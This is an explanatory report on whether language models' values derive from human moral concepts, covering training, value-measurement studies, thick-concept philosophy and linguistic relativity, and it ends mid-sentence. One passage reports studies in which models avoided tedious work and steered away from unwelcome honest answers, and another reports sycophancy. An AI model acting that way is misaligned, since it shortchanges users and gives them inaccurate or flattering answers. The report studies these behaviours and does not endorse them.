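# How far a language model's values are made of inherited human concepts

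## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. People ask assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about marriages, careers and quarrels with their parents, and the answers tend to favour some ways of living over others. Human writing does the same when it describes people as loyal or treacherous and acts as kind or cruel, and anyone who learns these words also learns a good deal of praise and blame. Researchers disagree about how much of what a model favours comes from these inherited categories, and how much comes from the later training in which a company shapes the model's behaviour, or from somewhere else.

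### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and training adjusts them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides training into two stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The training text often contains trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

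Nobody tells the network at this stage what is good or bad, but prediction still requires some understanding of what people care about. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which a man must recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. To continue it well, a model has to track what both of them want. A story about a son who leaves his sick mother alone requires the same, and its continuation also depends on what the neighbours will think of him.

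Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Developers often use a separate reward model to score answers in place of a human judge.

Millière and Buckner warn against assuming that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy. So the training method alone cannot settle whether a model has values, and answering that question requires examining the finished model.

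### What researchers measure

Early work used opinion surveys, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), and many researchers still use them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes multiple-choice questions from American polls and keeps only those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. If a model matches the first group $n_1$ times and the second $n_2$ times, its agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, and 0.5 means it leans neither way. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) lets the model answer in its own words. It uses 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, collects five answers to each, and has another model classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's "value" on a topic is then the average probability of each stance. This measure is precise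 but leaves out the model's reasons, so a model that opposes immigration out of concern for wages gets the same three numbers as one that opposes it out of dislike for foreigners.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models trade values off against each other, using 5,728 real dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit. GPT-4o named the value behind each option, and the researchers sorted the resulting 2,288 labels into four broad groups. Three models then chose between the options. The winning rate of group $i$ over group $j$ is the share of dilemmas between the two in which a model prefers $i$. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Human annotators accepted 92% of a sample of the labels, but the study still describes the models' values in a vocabulary that came from a language model, which is awkward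 if the question is where that vocabulary comes from.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including whether to pursue a career against parents' wishes and whether an eldest child should move abroad. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with World Values Survey answers from ten countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The direction of this gap is more reliable than its size, because a model's score for a piece of advice and a rescaled survey answer about obedience may not be on the same scale.

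Other studies look at what models do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also steered away from questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes a test of concern for animals in which a model acts as a travel agent with authority to buy and is judged by what it books.

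Researchers disagree somewhat about which of a model's responses count as conduct and which are only statements. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which researchers told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley. The model had no reason to think it really faced the choice, so they consider its answer only a statement. The same criticism seems to apply to the Reddit dilemmas.

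The distinction matters because a model's account of itself is poor evidence of what it will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that frontier models have become better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but are no better than smaller models at identifying which tendencies are their own. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure behind its judgments in many contexts. This report counts actions as well as judgments, so it uses "values" to mean a model's stable tendencies to favour some things over others in what it says, chooses and does, whether or not it feels anything.

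### Conceptual schemes and filial piety

A conceptual scheme is the set of categories through which a person, a community or a model sorts the world. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to speak of schemes so different that nobody could translate between them, but schemes can differ in much milder ways. For example, two languages may both have a name for something, but their speakers may use it very differently.

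The phrase "filial piety", for example, covers the love, respect and care that children owe their parents and, on many accounts, obedience too. It is the standard English translation of the Chinese *xiao*. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) describes *xiao* as the central pillar of Confucian ethics, covering what parents and children owe each other, the order of the family and, by extension, the order of society. The paper says Western researchers usually use "filial norms" much more narrowly, to mean that grown children should support their ageing parents.

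Pew Research Center's *5 facts about Confucianism* reports that in surveys from 2016 to 2018, 84% of Chinese adults agreed that children should respect their father under all circumstances, and 88% agreed that children must try to bring honour to their parents. People also distinguish between kinds of filial piety. The psychologist Emma Buchtel told the South China Morning Post that university students call merely doing what one's parents say "foolish filial piety", and rate it as less important.

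The English phrase "filial piety" once named a natural and universal impulse with Christian associations, and writers saw China as a fine example of it. *Consequences of the conflation of xiao and filial piety in English* traces how the phrase took on darker connotations as writers tied it to *xiao*, until it came to mean something peculiar to China that might be holding the country back from modernity. A model that learned mostly from English would presumably have the concept, and might well have picked up the disapproval too.

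### Three questions in one

Suppose a woman asks a model whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. The model's answer depends on at least three things, which could each have a different origin.

One is the model's evaluative categories, the distinctions between good and bad it can draw. These determine whether it can classify leaving as something that might be unfilial, or can only weigh a career against a family's preferences. *CMoralEval* (2024), a Chinese test of models' moral judgment, lists filial piety among its basic moral principles. A model without that category could hardly do well on items about filial piety except by luck.

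A model's values also include its priorities, meaning how it ranks those categories when they conflict. Having a category does little to determine its rank. *What, exactly, is wrong with Confucian filial morality?* recounts at least a century of severe criticism of filial piety from people who understand the concept well. They think its favouritism towards kin corrupts Chinese society and want to remove it from the Confucian tradition. Models show the same kind of disagreement. *C-VARC* (2025) gave a range of models 10,998 dilemmas, each built from a conflict between Chinese social rules, and in 65.4% of them at least two models chose differently. A single dissenter is enough to count, so the figure overstates the disagreement between any given pair. In one dilemma, the DeepSeek models put personal safety first while the GPT and Llama models put helping others first, and both choices followed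 a recognised rule.

The last part of the question is about motivation, or whether the categories and priorities guide what the model does as well as what it says or recognises. The model might write movingly about the sick father and then, when acting as the woman's booking agent, fill every holiday with conferences.

Different parts of a model's values can also have different origins. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already have distinct internal directions for five kinds of moral concern, and that post-training rewires them. A category might consist of directions like these. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user's opinion, in 29 model families. It compared the items on which the base model gave way with those on which the released model did. On a scale where 1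 is a perfect match, the median base model scored 0.03. So a model can owe its moral vocabulary to pretraining and its particular pattern of sycophancy to what came afterwards. Anyone who says that a model's values "come from" human text should specify which part they mean.

### Causing a value and constituting it

Suppose a model does rank filial duty high, and that its training text is the reason. This could still mean two quite different things.

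Text may cause a model to hold a value, much as a geology textbook causes a student to believe that granite forms from cooling magma. The student could have got the same belief from a lecture, and the model might have got the same value from rewards or some other sort of data. Alternatively, the inherited concept may constitute the value, so that nobody could state or hold the value without it. The likeliest candidates are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. For example, someone with no notion of filial piety can still want to cook for her mother, send money home and avoid contradicting her father in public. If a list of such wants adds up to wanting to be filial, the concept is a convenient label. If something is always missing, however long the list grows, the concept is part of the value.

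Researchers in Chinese societies who used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, a scheme that ranks people's reasoning about dilemmas, found that they could not score many of the answers. Bedford and Yeh report that most of those answers concerned filial piety (*xiao*). But a scoring manual is a small and rigid set of categories, and a longer one might have covered these answers. Bedford and Yeh describe filial piety as two psychological patterns, one of affection and gratitude and one of obedience to a role, and propose that researchers look for both in parents and children anywhere. If that works, much of what *xiao* means can be expressed without the word.

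### Changing the text and holding the rest fixed

Researchers can test directly what the pretraining text contributes by changing it, keeping the rest of training the same, and seeing which values change. If $V(D, P)$ is the values they measure in a model with pretraining text $D$ and post-training $P$, the test compares $V(D_1, P)$ with $V(D_2, P)$.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran an experiment very close to this one. They pretrained several models from scratch, varied only the text about how AI systems behave, and then gave every model identical post-training. Each run took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time, which helps to explain why such experiments are rare. However, they did not change the moral vocabulary people use to describe each other.

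An easier version swaps the whole base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same preference data and procedure, and the Llama-based and Gemma-based models still ranked values differently. Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining text, so the cause is harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues instead keep the base model and change the post-training text, comparing $V(D, P_1)$ with $V(D, P_2)$. Both comparisons can find large differences in the same model, so evidence that post-training changes values is not evidence that pretraining doesn't.

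A null result would also need careful interpretation. If a developer deleted every document containing the word "filial" and the model's advice stayed the same, the model might still have learned the concept from thousands of stories about children who nurse their parents. The test also only identifies causes. The claim that a value is made of a concept is stronger, because it implies that no later training could install the value without also teaching the missing concept.

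### Four answers

One answer is that a model inherits nearly all its values from its pretraining text, and later training changes them only temporarily. Tice and colleagues cite the finding closest to this view, in which models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

Another view is that pretraining supplies the options and post-training selects among them. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, for example, the options are characters that the language model has learned to simulate.

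A third answer is that post-training mostly determines a model's values. Tice and colleagues describe the assumption behind this answer, that pretraining produces a fairly neutral model for later training to shape. Bhatia and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values a model expresses, though they leave pretraining for later work.

The remaining answer is that the concepts don't belong to humans in particular. Children everywhere start out helpless, and parents grow old. On this view, any learner with enough information about such creatures would form something like the concept of looking after the people who raised you, and language models just happen to get that information from human writing.

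## How a word can carry a value

Philosophers call wrong, good, right and ought thin concepts, because they evaluate while describing almost nothing. A listener told only that Anna did something wrong has little idea what she did. Thick concepts, such as cruel, loyal and filial, describe as well as evaluate. If the listener is told that Anna was cruel, they learn that a person or an animal suffered and that the speaker thinks badly of her for it.

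The terminology comes from Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples include treachery, brutality, courage and gratitude. He calls such concepts "world-guided", because whether they apply depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because when one applies it usually gives somebody a reason to do something. Other reasons can outweigh that one. A person may have to tell a lie, but the fact that it is a lie still counts against telling it. The boundary between thick and thin concepts is rough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that even "ought" may contain some description, if it applies only to what a person can do.

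Williams thought philosophers had concentrated on the thin words because they believed the thick ones were only compounds of them. R. M. Hare gave the clearest account of thick words as compounds. For Hare, to call an act treacherous is to say that it has a certain character, and that one ought not to do acts of that character. The description determines which acts count, and "ought" adds the condemnation. If Hare is right, a language model could learn which acts people call treacherous, much as it learns which animals they call mammals, without learning to condemn those acts.

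### The disentangling argument

In 1981 John McDowell argued that the two parts do not come apart so easily. Croom (2010), in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, quotes his argument at length and defends it. Applied to "cruel", it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose "cruel" consists of a neutral description plus an attitude towards whatever fits it.
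2. The description alone then determines which acts are cruel. So a person could learn the description and apply "cruel" correctly to new acts, with no idea why anybody minds cruelty.
3. Nobody could do that.
4. So "cruel" does not consist of a neutral description plus an attitude.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, whose appeal is easiest to see when one tries to write a neutral description of "cruel." "Causes pain" applies to the dentist but not to the man who lets a child go on believing that her dead dog is coming home. "Causes needless suffering" is better, but anyone who calls suffering needless has already judged that nothing worth having came of it. Croom makes the same point about courage. If courage means strength and determination in the face of conflict, it includes a man who wants to read in a hospital room full of crying babies and resolves to slap each one until it stops.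 Nobody would call him courageous. Requiring the determination to be "appropriate" would exclude him, but "appropriate" is itself an evaluation.

Failing to find a neutral description doesn't prove that there isn't one. McDowell also draws on Wittgenstein's work on rules. Any list of past examples is compatible with many ways of continuing, and Williams holds that how people continue depends on the interest the concept represents. A person who had seen fifty cruel acts but saw no point in grouping them would not know whether a week of silence at the dinner table was also cruel. The underlying claim, which philosophers call "shapelessness", is that no neutral similarity unites cruel acts, so anyone who wants to see what they share has to look at what is bad about them.

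Some imaginary concepts can be neatly separated into a description and an evaluation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented a tribe, the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" when someone kills an outsider in the face of danger, and who glory in such acts. An anthropologist could easily learn to apply "gopa" without feeling or understanding the glory. But Gibbard wrote the definition himself, and nobody has managed to write a purely descriptive one for "cruel".

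### Learning the word from text

McDowell's outsider has to work from neutral features of what people do. A language model's pretraining data also contains people's attitudes to what is done, because "cruel" appears in letters of apology, court judgments and novels in which a daughter never speaks to her father again. So the argument doesn't rule out a model learning the word, but it does have implications for what a model must have learned if it succeeds.

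Suppose a model applies "cruel" correctly to acts that appear nowhere in its training text. It must be relying on some similarity between these acts and the ones in the text, since a memorized list would not include them. If shapelessness is true, that similarity is evaluative. The model would then have learned one of the evaluative categories of the people who wrote the text, and a developer could not build a model that used human moral vocabulary well without it learning something about what humans praise and blame.

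*Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that a thick concept might have a neutral equivalent that is no part of the word's meaning, as H<sub>2</sub>O is equivalent to water although people used the word "water" for centuries without knowing that. A network with billions of weights might find such an equivalent for "cruel", one far too intricate for anyone to write down. People's failure to write a definition is weak evidence against this, since the network doesn't have to write one either. If the network did find an equivalent, the model's success would instead be evidence that shapelessness is false.

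For a learner that has only text, the evaluative route looks much easier, because many of the available clues ("monster", "ashamed", "how could you") are themselves evaluative. But a model might learn from them only that "cruel" goes with angry prose, and so miss cruelty that an official describes in a flatly worded memo. It could still do well on ordinary examples, which is why *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) investigates whether the apparently moral components of 14 models respond to moral content or only to cue words.

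### Can the attitude come apart from the description?

Separabilists think that description and attitude are distinct parts of a thick concept. One of their good arguments grew out of Hare's dispute with Philippa Foot. Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and therefore bad in a way. But the same pattern seems to work for words whose values one rejects. It would require anyone who accepts that something is an overt sexual display to accept that it is lewd, and therefore bad in a way, yet plenty of people see nothing bad in such a display. They can still put the word in scare quotes and use it only to describe. (Hare used an ethnic slur where later writers use "lewd".)

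Simon Blackburn adds that moral criticism depends on this kind of separation. He thinks that people who call grown women "cute" are responding to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration or envy. To object to this, a critic has to distinguish what these people notice from how they respond to it. Blackburn also observes that the attitude a word expresses can reverse. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a complaint about someone whose job is to entertain guests.

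These examples show that a person who already knows a thick word can drop or reverse the attitude it carries, but not that anyone could learn the word without ever having understood that attitude. Someone who writes "lewd" in scare quotes, for instance, usually knows what other people find objectionable.

Some recent separabilists accept this. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that a distribution is just if it is good and has certain properties that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of "just" doesn't specify those properties. This definition separates goodness from description, but nobody can tell which distributions a community will call just without finding out which properties its members think make a distribution good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* therefore concludes that McDowell's argument defeats only views on which a thick concept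 applies to exactly the same things as some neutral description.

So on Elstein and Hurka's view, too, a model has to learn what people value in order to use their words. Their disagreement with McDowell matters more for whether the inherited concepts constitute a model's values. If courage is made up of "good" and a description of accepting harm for the sake of something greater, a learner who had those parts could form the concept without encountering the word. The same might be true of filial piety, and human writing would then be a convenient place to learn how the parts combine. If McDowell is right that there are no such parts, a learner has to acquire the concept as a whole.

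Pekka Väyrynen thinks the attitude belongs to how people use the word, not to its meaning, as both sides usually assume. His evidence is that people who object to the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, and just as reluctant to say that she isn't, to ask whether she is, or to say that if she is chaste then so is Tristan. None of these other sentences asserts that Isolde is chaste, so if approval were part of what one asserts by calling her chaste, it ought to disappear from them. Speakers can also set the usual attitude aside in the right context, as when someone complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes for better next year. Väyrynen explains that everyone knows people who say "chaste" mostly approve of chastity, so the approval stays in the background of the conversation until somebody objects to it.

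Experiments by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter provide evidence against Väyrynen's view. Ordinary speakers found it close to contradictory to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish but not bad in any way. Väyrynen can accommodate this, because he denies only that the attitude is part of the word's meaning, and background assumptions can also be hard to cancel. He has more difficulty saying what "chaste" describes without the approval, because like Hare, he has few neutral paraphrases. He suspects that thick words depend heavily on context, which would explain why no single paraphrase fits every use.

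Even if Väyrynen is right, a language model would probably absorb the attitude, because it learns from text that records how people use words. If he is right, though, the link between word and attitude is a fact about speakers, and a different body of text could loosen it, much as English writers gradually changed what "filial piety" suggested. One could also think about the acts the word describes without the attitude. This weakens the claim that inherited concepts make up a model's values, but not the claim that they cause those values.

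### Understanding a value without holding it

Williams largely accepts McDowell's argument but adds a qualification that matters for language models. He says an insightful observer can follow a community's use of a thick concept, predict it and even take part in discussions about it without sharing the community's values. An atheist anthropologist studying a village may know better than most of the villagers what counts as blasphemy there. Williams says the observer has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of the concept, but the concept "may not really be his".

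Williams gives an example from school slang. Pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and everyone understands that only members of the school may use the name. An outsider cannot properly say in his own voice that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can report that Smith said so and add that what Smith said is true. Williams regards thick concepts as a deeper case of the same thing, in which the outsider has no other word for exactly what the insiders are talking about.

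In *Thickness and Theory*, T. M. Scanlon finds a tension in Williams's view. Williams wants judgments such as "he is a coward" to count as knowledge, because the world makes them true. But if people can apply the concept only under the guidance of an evaluative perspective, it is harder to see how the world alone could make those judgments true. Scanlon's worry also gives some reason to doubt that any well-informed learner would form the same concepts as humans. A learner who knew every neutral fact about a village but had no access to its perspective might never form the concept "chaste". The learner would more plausibly form the concept "looking after the people who raised you", since it seems to depend less on a local point of view.

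A language model resembles Williams's observer in many ways. It can explain why a family would call a decision unfilial, predict what they would say about a slightly different decision, and write a reply for someone who thinks filial piety is a form of oppression. But Williams's observer belongs to another community, whose thick concepts he uses to make his own judgments. A base model has no obvious community of its own, and it is more like a large troupe of actors than a single visitor. For example, it will continue a sermon in the preacher's vocabulary and a parody of that sermon in the parodist's.

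Post-training may give the assistant something more like its own point of view on values. One sign would be a stable difference between the concepts it uses in its own voice and those it only attributes to others. For example, it might tell a user that a message "would be cruel" but that her parents "may see this as unfilial". It would then be an insider for cruelty and an observer for filial piety, even if it applied both words equally well. This would be evidence only about how the assistant talks, not about whether it avoids cruelty when carrying out tasks.

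### Whether moral judgment motivates by itself

An anthropologist can call an act blasphemous and then do it without contradiction. It is harder to make sense of someone who sincerely calls an act wrong but has no inclination to avoid it. Motivational internalists think no such person can exist. On Bromwich's (2013) definition, they hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Most internalists add that the motivation may be weak, and that depression or stronger desires can defeat it. Externalists think that moral judgment and motivation are separate, and that most people happen to have both.

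The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes Michael Smith's argument for internalism. Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson persuades her that it is permissible, and everyone expects Jones to stop protesting. Internalism explains why her motivation follows her judgment. Smith argues that an externalist has to explain this change by a standing desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks somebody who helped her friends only out of this desire would be making a fetish of morality. Externalists such as David Copp and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir reply that a good person can want to be moral and also care about her friends directly.

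Externalists also point to apparent amoralists, including psychopaths and some people with severe depression, who seem to know what is wrong without being moved by it. Internalists usually answer that a true amoralist either is not competent with moral words or uses them in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense. For example, a criminal hoping for a shorter sentence might tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong".

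According to internalism, a moral judgment gives whoever makes it at least some motivation to act on it. This doesn't guarantee that a language model that condemns fraud is motivated to avoid it, because internalism is a thesis about what counts as a moral judgment. If the model condemns fraud and then commits it without any sign of reluctance, an internalist can conclude that the condemnation was never a sincere judgment. The condemnation therefore can't establish the model's motivation, since researchers would have to know about the motivation first to tell whether the condemnation was sincere. On both internalism and externalism, they have to look at what the model does to learn about its motivation, though externalists reach that conclusion more directly.

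Smith's example is more useful as the basis for an experiment. A researcher could argue a model out of a moral view and then see whether its conduct changes in tasks where nobody mentions that view. In humans, conduct seems to change with moral views regularly enough that internalists and externalists both try to explain it, although Copp doubts that the connection is as regular as people suppose. Researchers shouldn't assume the same connection exists in a model, where it might hold for honesty but not for loyalty.

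Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that current language models do not reason morally. Lu says they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next token and cannot work out for themselves which principles they ought to follow. They also lack "moral intentionality", the intention to do right based on principles reached through one's own reasoning. In Lu's view, a future AI could have this intentionality without feelings or consciousness, because states that organise its plans and guide its actions would be enough.

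The functional approach is sensible, but the case against current models is weak. It rests on how they produce text, which is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. The requirement that principles come from one's own reasoning is also very demanding. Someone who learned kindness from her grandmother and never thought about it again would seem to fail it, but most people would still say she intends to be kind.

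### "LLMs grasp morality in concept"

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) makes the boldest claim about what text alone can teach. It begins with a theory of meaning in which a concept is a web of relations. The concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness, such as impartiality, reward for effort, and a child's protest when her brother gets more. A society's concept of fairness includes all the ways its members use the idea, even where they contradict each other. Pock and colleagues call this society-wide system of meaning the "social totality".

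They also argue that all text taken together is a good model of society as a whole, and that a language model that has learned from enough text is a small copy of it. Values such as fairness exist largely in what people say to one another, so the model doesn't need a body to learn them. They conclude that a base model already grasps morality "in concept", and is in that sense already aligned with human values. In their view, later alignment training "chisels away" the moral systems the model contains and leaves behind the particular values of the people who did the training.

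This is fairly plausible as a claim about grasping. The web around "unfair" includes the resentment of people who get less than their share and the excuses of people who take more. It therefore includes the word's evaluative point, as McDowell's argument requires. Pock and colleagues acknowledge that the copy is incomplete, since it largely leaves out cultures whose traditions are oral.

Their treatment of mistakes is less convincing. They imagine a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, and suggest that researchers might read this as a sign of a real system of moral meaning before correcting it as an error. That could sometimes be right, since some people value loyalty to friends very highly. But on McDowell's account, part of mastering a concept is being able to recognise when one has misapplied it. If researchers can always treat a strange verdict as evidence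 of some community's outlook, no verdict can count against the claim that the model has the concept.

The larger difficulty is that grasping values is different from being aligned with them. Williams's observer is also aligned "in concept" with people whose values he rejects, and a skilled torturer needs an excellent grasp of cruelty. Pock and colleagues come close to conceding this in an appendix, where they say that language models do not have intentions as people do and cannot prioritise one context over another, so a model can hold many conflicting meanings of the same word at once. Such a system would have many evaluative categories but no stable priorities, and little that could count as motivation. A model may need some of the narrowing they regret in order to favour anything consistently.

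Of the existing methods, they prefer Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit a written list of principles. They point out that the list could take any form, because the model already understands the principles. The model would presumably use the same understanding to follow a list that rewarded cruelty.

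## What language and upbringing do to human values

Children also learn words like "cruel" and "loyal" from the people around them, and psychologists have studied children for far longer than anyone has studied language models. The human evidence gives only limited support to the idea that the words people grow up with determine what they value. Language does affect thought, but most of the measured effects are small, and people seem to acquire much of what they value in other ways. Stronger evidence that words determine human values would be a good reason to expect the same of a model trained on those words.

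### What Whorf claimed

Linguistic relativity is the thesis that the language a person speaks influences how they think. Linguistic determinism is the much stronger thesis that language determines what a person can think. If determinism were true, someone whose language had no word for filial piety could not form the idea. With relativity alone, they could form the idea but might notice unfilial behaviour less often, or need a whole sentence to describe it.

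People often credit both ideas to the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, and his writing gives some support to each. Whorf (1940), in *Science and Linguistics*, wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages", and that nobody can talk without accepting the classifications of their speech community. But he also wrote that observers with the same evidence will form different pictures of the universe unless their languages are similar or "can in some way be calibrated". He thought that a linguist who knew many very different languages would come closest to describing nature impartially. That view is hard to reconcile with strict determinism, because comparing languages takes thought that is not confined to any one of them. Casasanto, in *Linguistic relativity*, points out that Whorf never stated a single "Whorfian hypothesis".

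In *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, Whorf (1941) gives examples from his insurance work. Workers took great care around full gasoline drums but smoked around "empty" ones, which were perhaps more dangerous because they contained explosive vapour. Whorf blamed the word "empty", which suggests there is nothing to worry about. The word is a little like a thick concept here, since it describes the drum and implies a judgment about its safety. His evidence is weak, though, because he had only accident reports and nothing to compare them with. Workers who didn't know about the vapour might have smoked beside the drums whatever they called them. Whorf himself denied that there was anything as definite as a correlation between language and culture, and gave as a counterexample the Hopi and the Ute, whose languages he considered about as similar as English and German.

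### Blue squares and feminine foxes

Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues tested whether this affects how quickly people tell blues apart. They showed Russian and English speakers one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower squares matched it. All three squares stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember a colour.

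When the shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,288 milliseconds if all the squares belonged to the same Russian category, and 1,164 if the wrong answer belonged to the other category. English speakers showed no such advantage. Russian speakers kept an advantage of 109 milliseconds when they also had to remember a spatial pattern. When they instead had to rehearse a string of digits silently, which occupies the language system, they were 64 milliseconds slower if the wrong answer belonged to the other category, a difference small enough to be chance.

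So the Russian speakers' advantage seems to come from using the words during the task. Kapelle and Flecken (2025), who reviewed 72 experimental papers on language and colour in *Perceiving colour through a language lens*, take the disappearance of the effect to suggest that Russian speakers' underlying colour categories are not fundamentally different in structure. Later results are less consistent, and in a few experiments verbal distraction strengthened the effect of categories. In the original data, Russian speakers with no second task were also less accurate on close pairs that crossed the boundary (87% correct against 93%), so some of their speed may have been haste. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because they showed a similar advantage during the spatial task without this loss of accuracy.

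Grammatical gender is a better test of whether language affects values, because people have many attitudes about what is masculine and feminine. A bed is masculine in Italian and feminine in Spanish. If Italian speakers thought of beds as more manly than Spanish speakers did, grammar would be spreading those attitudes to objects that have nothing to do with gender. A systematic review of 43 pieces of research, with 5,895 participants, found that support for this idea depended heavily on the task and that most of it could be explained equally well in other ways. In the most common task, people choose a male or female voice for an object. There is no right answer, so participants may well use the noun's grammatical gender to decide.

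*Feminine fox, not so feminine box* (Brand, Preininger and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 4,621 participants and 1,208 items. They compared English speakers with Czech speakers, whose language has grammatical gender, and also tested Czech speakers in English. For animals, grammatical gender affected the Czech speakers' ideas of masculine and feminine in both explicit and implicit tasks, even when they were working in English. For objects, the evidence was much weaker and came almost entirely from explicit tasks. The difference may be due to the fact that animals have a biological sex.

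### Does grammar change how people live?

We can't infer much about values from any of this. French speakers have to choose between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous* whenever they address someone, and one might expect this to make them more concerned with rank. The economist Keith Chen argued that people save less if their language, like English, usually marks the future as different from the present, because this makes the future feel more distant. If he were right, a minor feature of grammar would affect how much people care about their own old age.

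In *Language, Thought, and Reality*, Pepinsky repeated Chen's analysis and found that the result does not hold once the statistics properly account for uncertainty. He also argues that the field's usual methods can easily find effects of grammar that do not exist. This is partly because people who speak the same language also tend to share schools, laws and a history, so a survey of ten thousand of them provides far fewer than ten thousand independent tests of grammar's effects.

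Experiments on bilinguals avoid some of this, because researchers can assign the language at random. But Pepinsky calls language a "bundled treatment". One experiment on attitudes to time compared Russian, which marks the future, with Estonian, which doesn't. Russian also has gendered pronouns and six grammatical cases, while Estonian has no gendered pronouns and fourteen cases, and any of these differences could explain a difference in attitudes. Pepinsky thinks the only decisive experiment would be to raise babies in languages that differ in exactly one respect, which would be unethical.

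Casasanto thinks critics underrate what language can do. English speakers usually describe time as a length ("a long night"), while Greek speakers more often describe it as an amount ("a big night"). He and his colleagues asked people to reproduce how long a growing line or a filling container had stayed on a screen. English speakers tended to overestimate the duration of longer lines, and Greek speakers that of fuller containers. After about 20 minutes of practice with Greek-style expressions, English speakers made the same mistakes as Greek speakers. Dutch speakers, who describe musical pitch as high or low, showed a similar effect for pitch. The effect was equally strong when they did a verbal task at the same time, so it did not depend on silently naming the notes.

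The pitch experiments also suggest that language strengthens associations people already have from experience more easily than it creates new ones. Farsi speakers call low notes thick and high notes thin, and Dutch speakers soon picked up this association with practice. The same amount of practice with the reverse association had no effect. Large things tend to make deeper sounds, and Dutch infants already link thickness with low pitch at four months. If moral words work the same way, which is only a guess, they would mostly change how people rank concerns they already have.

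Exact numbers may be an exception. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for them. In a study by Michael Frank and colleagues that Casasanto describes, the Pirahã could match a row of up to ten objects almost perfectly while they could see it. They usually failed with more than four when they had to keep track of an exact number, for example of nuts dropped into a can. Casasanto concludes that people need a list of counting words to form an idea such as "exactly five". If so, words help make the concept possible, as in the claim that nobody could fully value filial piety without the concept of it. He acknowledges that the study could not separate the Pirahã language from the rest of Pirahã culture. Counting is also unusual because children learn to recite the words in order before they work out what the words are for. It is hard to see an equivalent for kindness, and Casasanto reports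 no effects of language in any moral domain.

### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

In one well-studied case, language changes people's moral answers. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave this dilemma to 725 native speakers of Spanish or English who had learned the other language. Only 18% of those who read it in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 44% of those who read it in the foreign one.

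Readers chose to push more often in a foreign language than in their native one. Native English speakers chose to push more often in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%), while native Spanish speakers chose to push more often in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%). A difference in moral concepts between the two languages would not explain this pattern. If Spanish made the common good more prominent, for instance, it should have moved both groups in the same direction.

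Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 effect sizes from studies of 9,672 people. They measured the effect with $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{mean score in the foreign language} - \text{mean score in the native language}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

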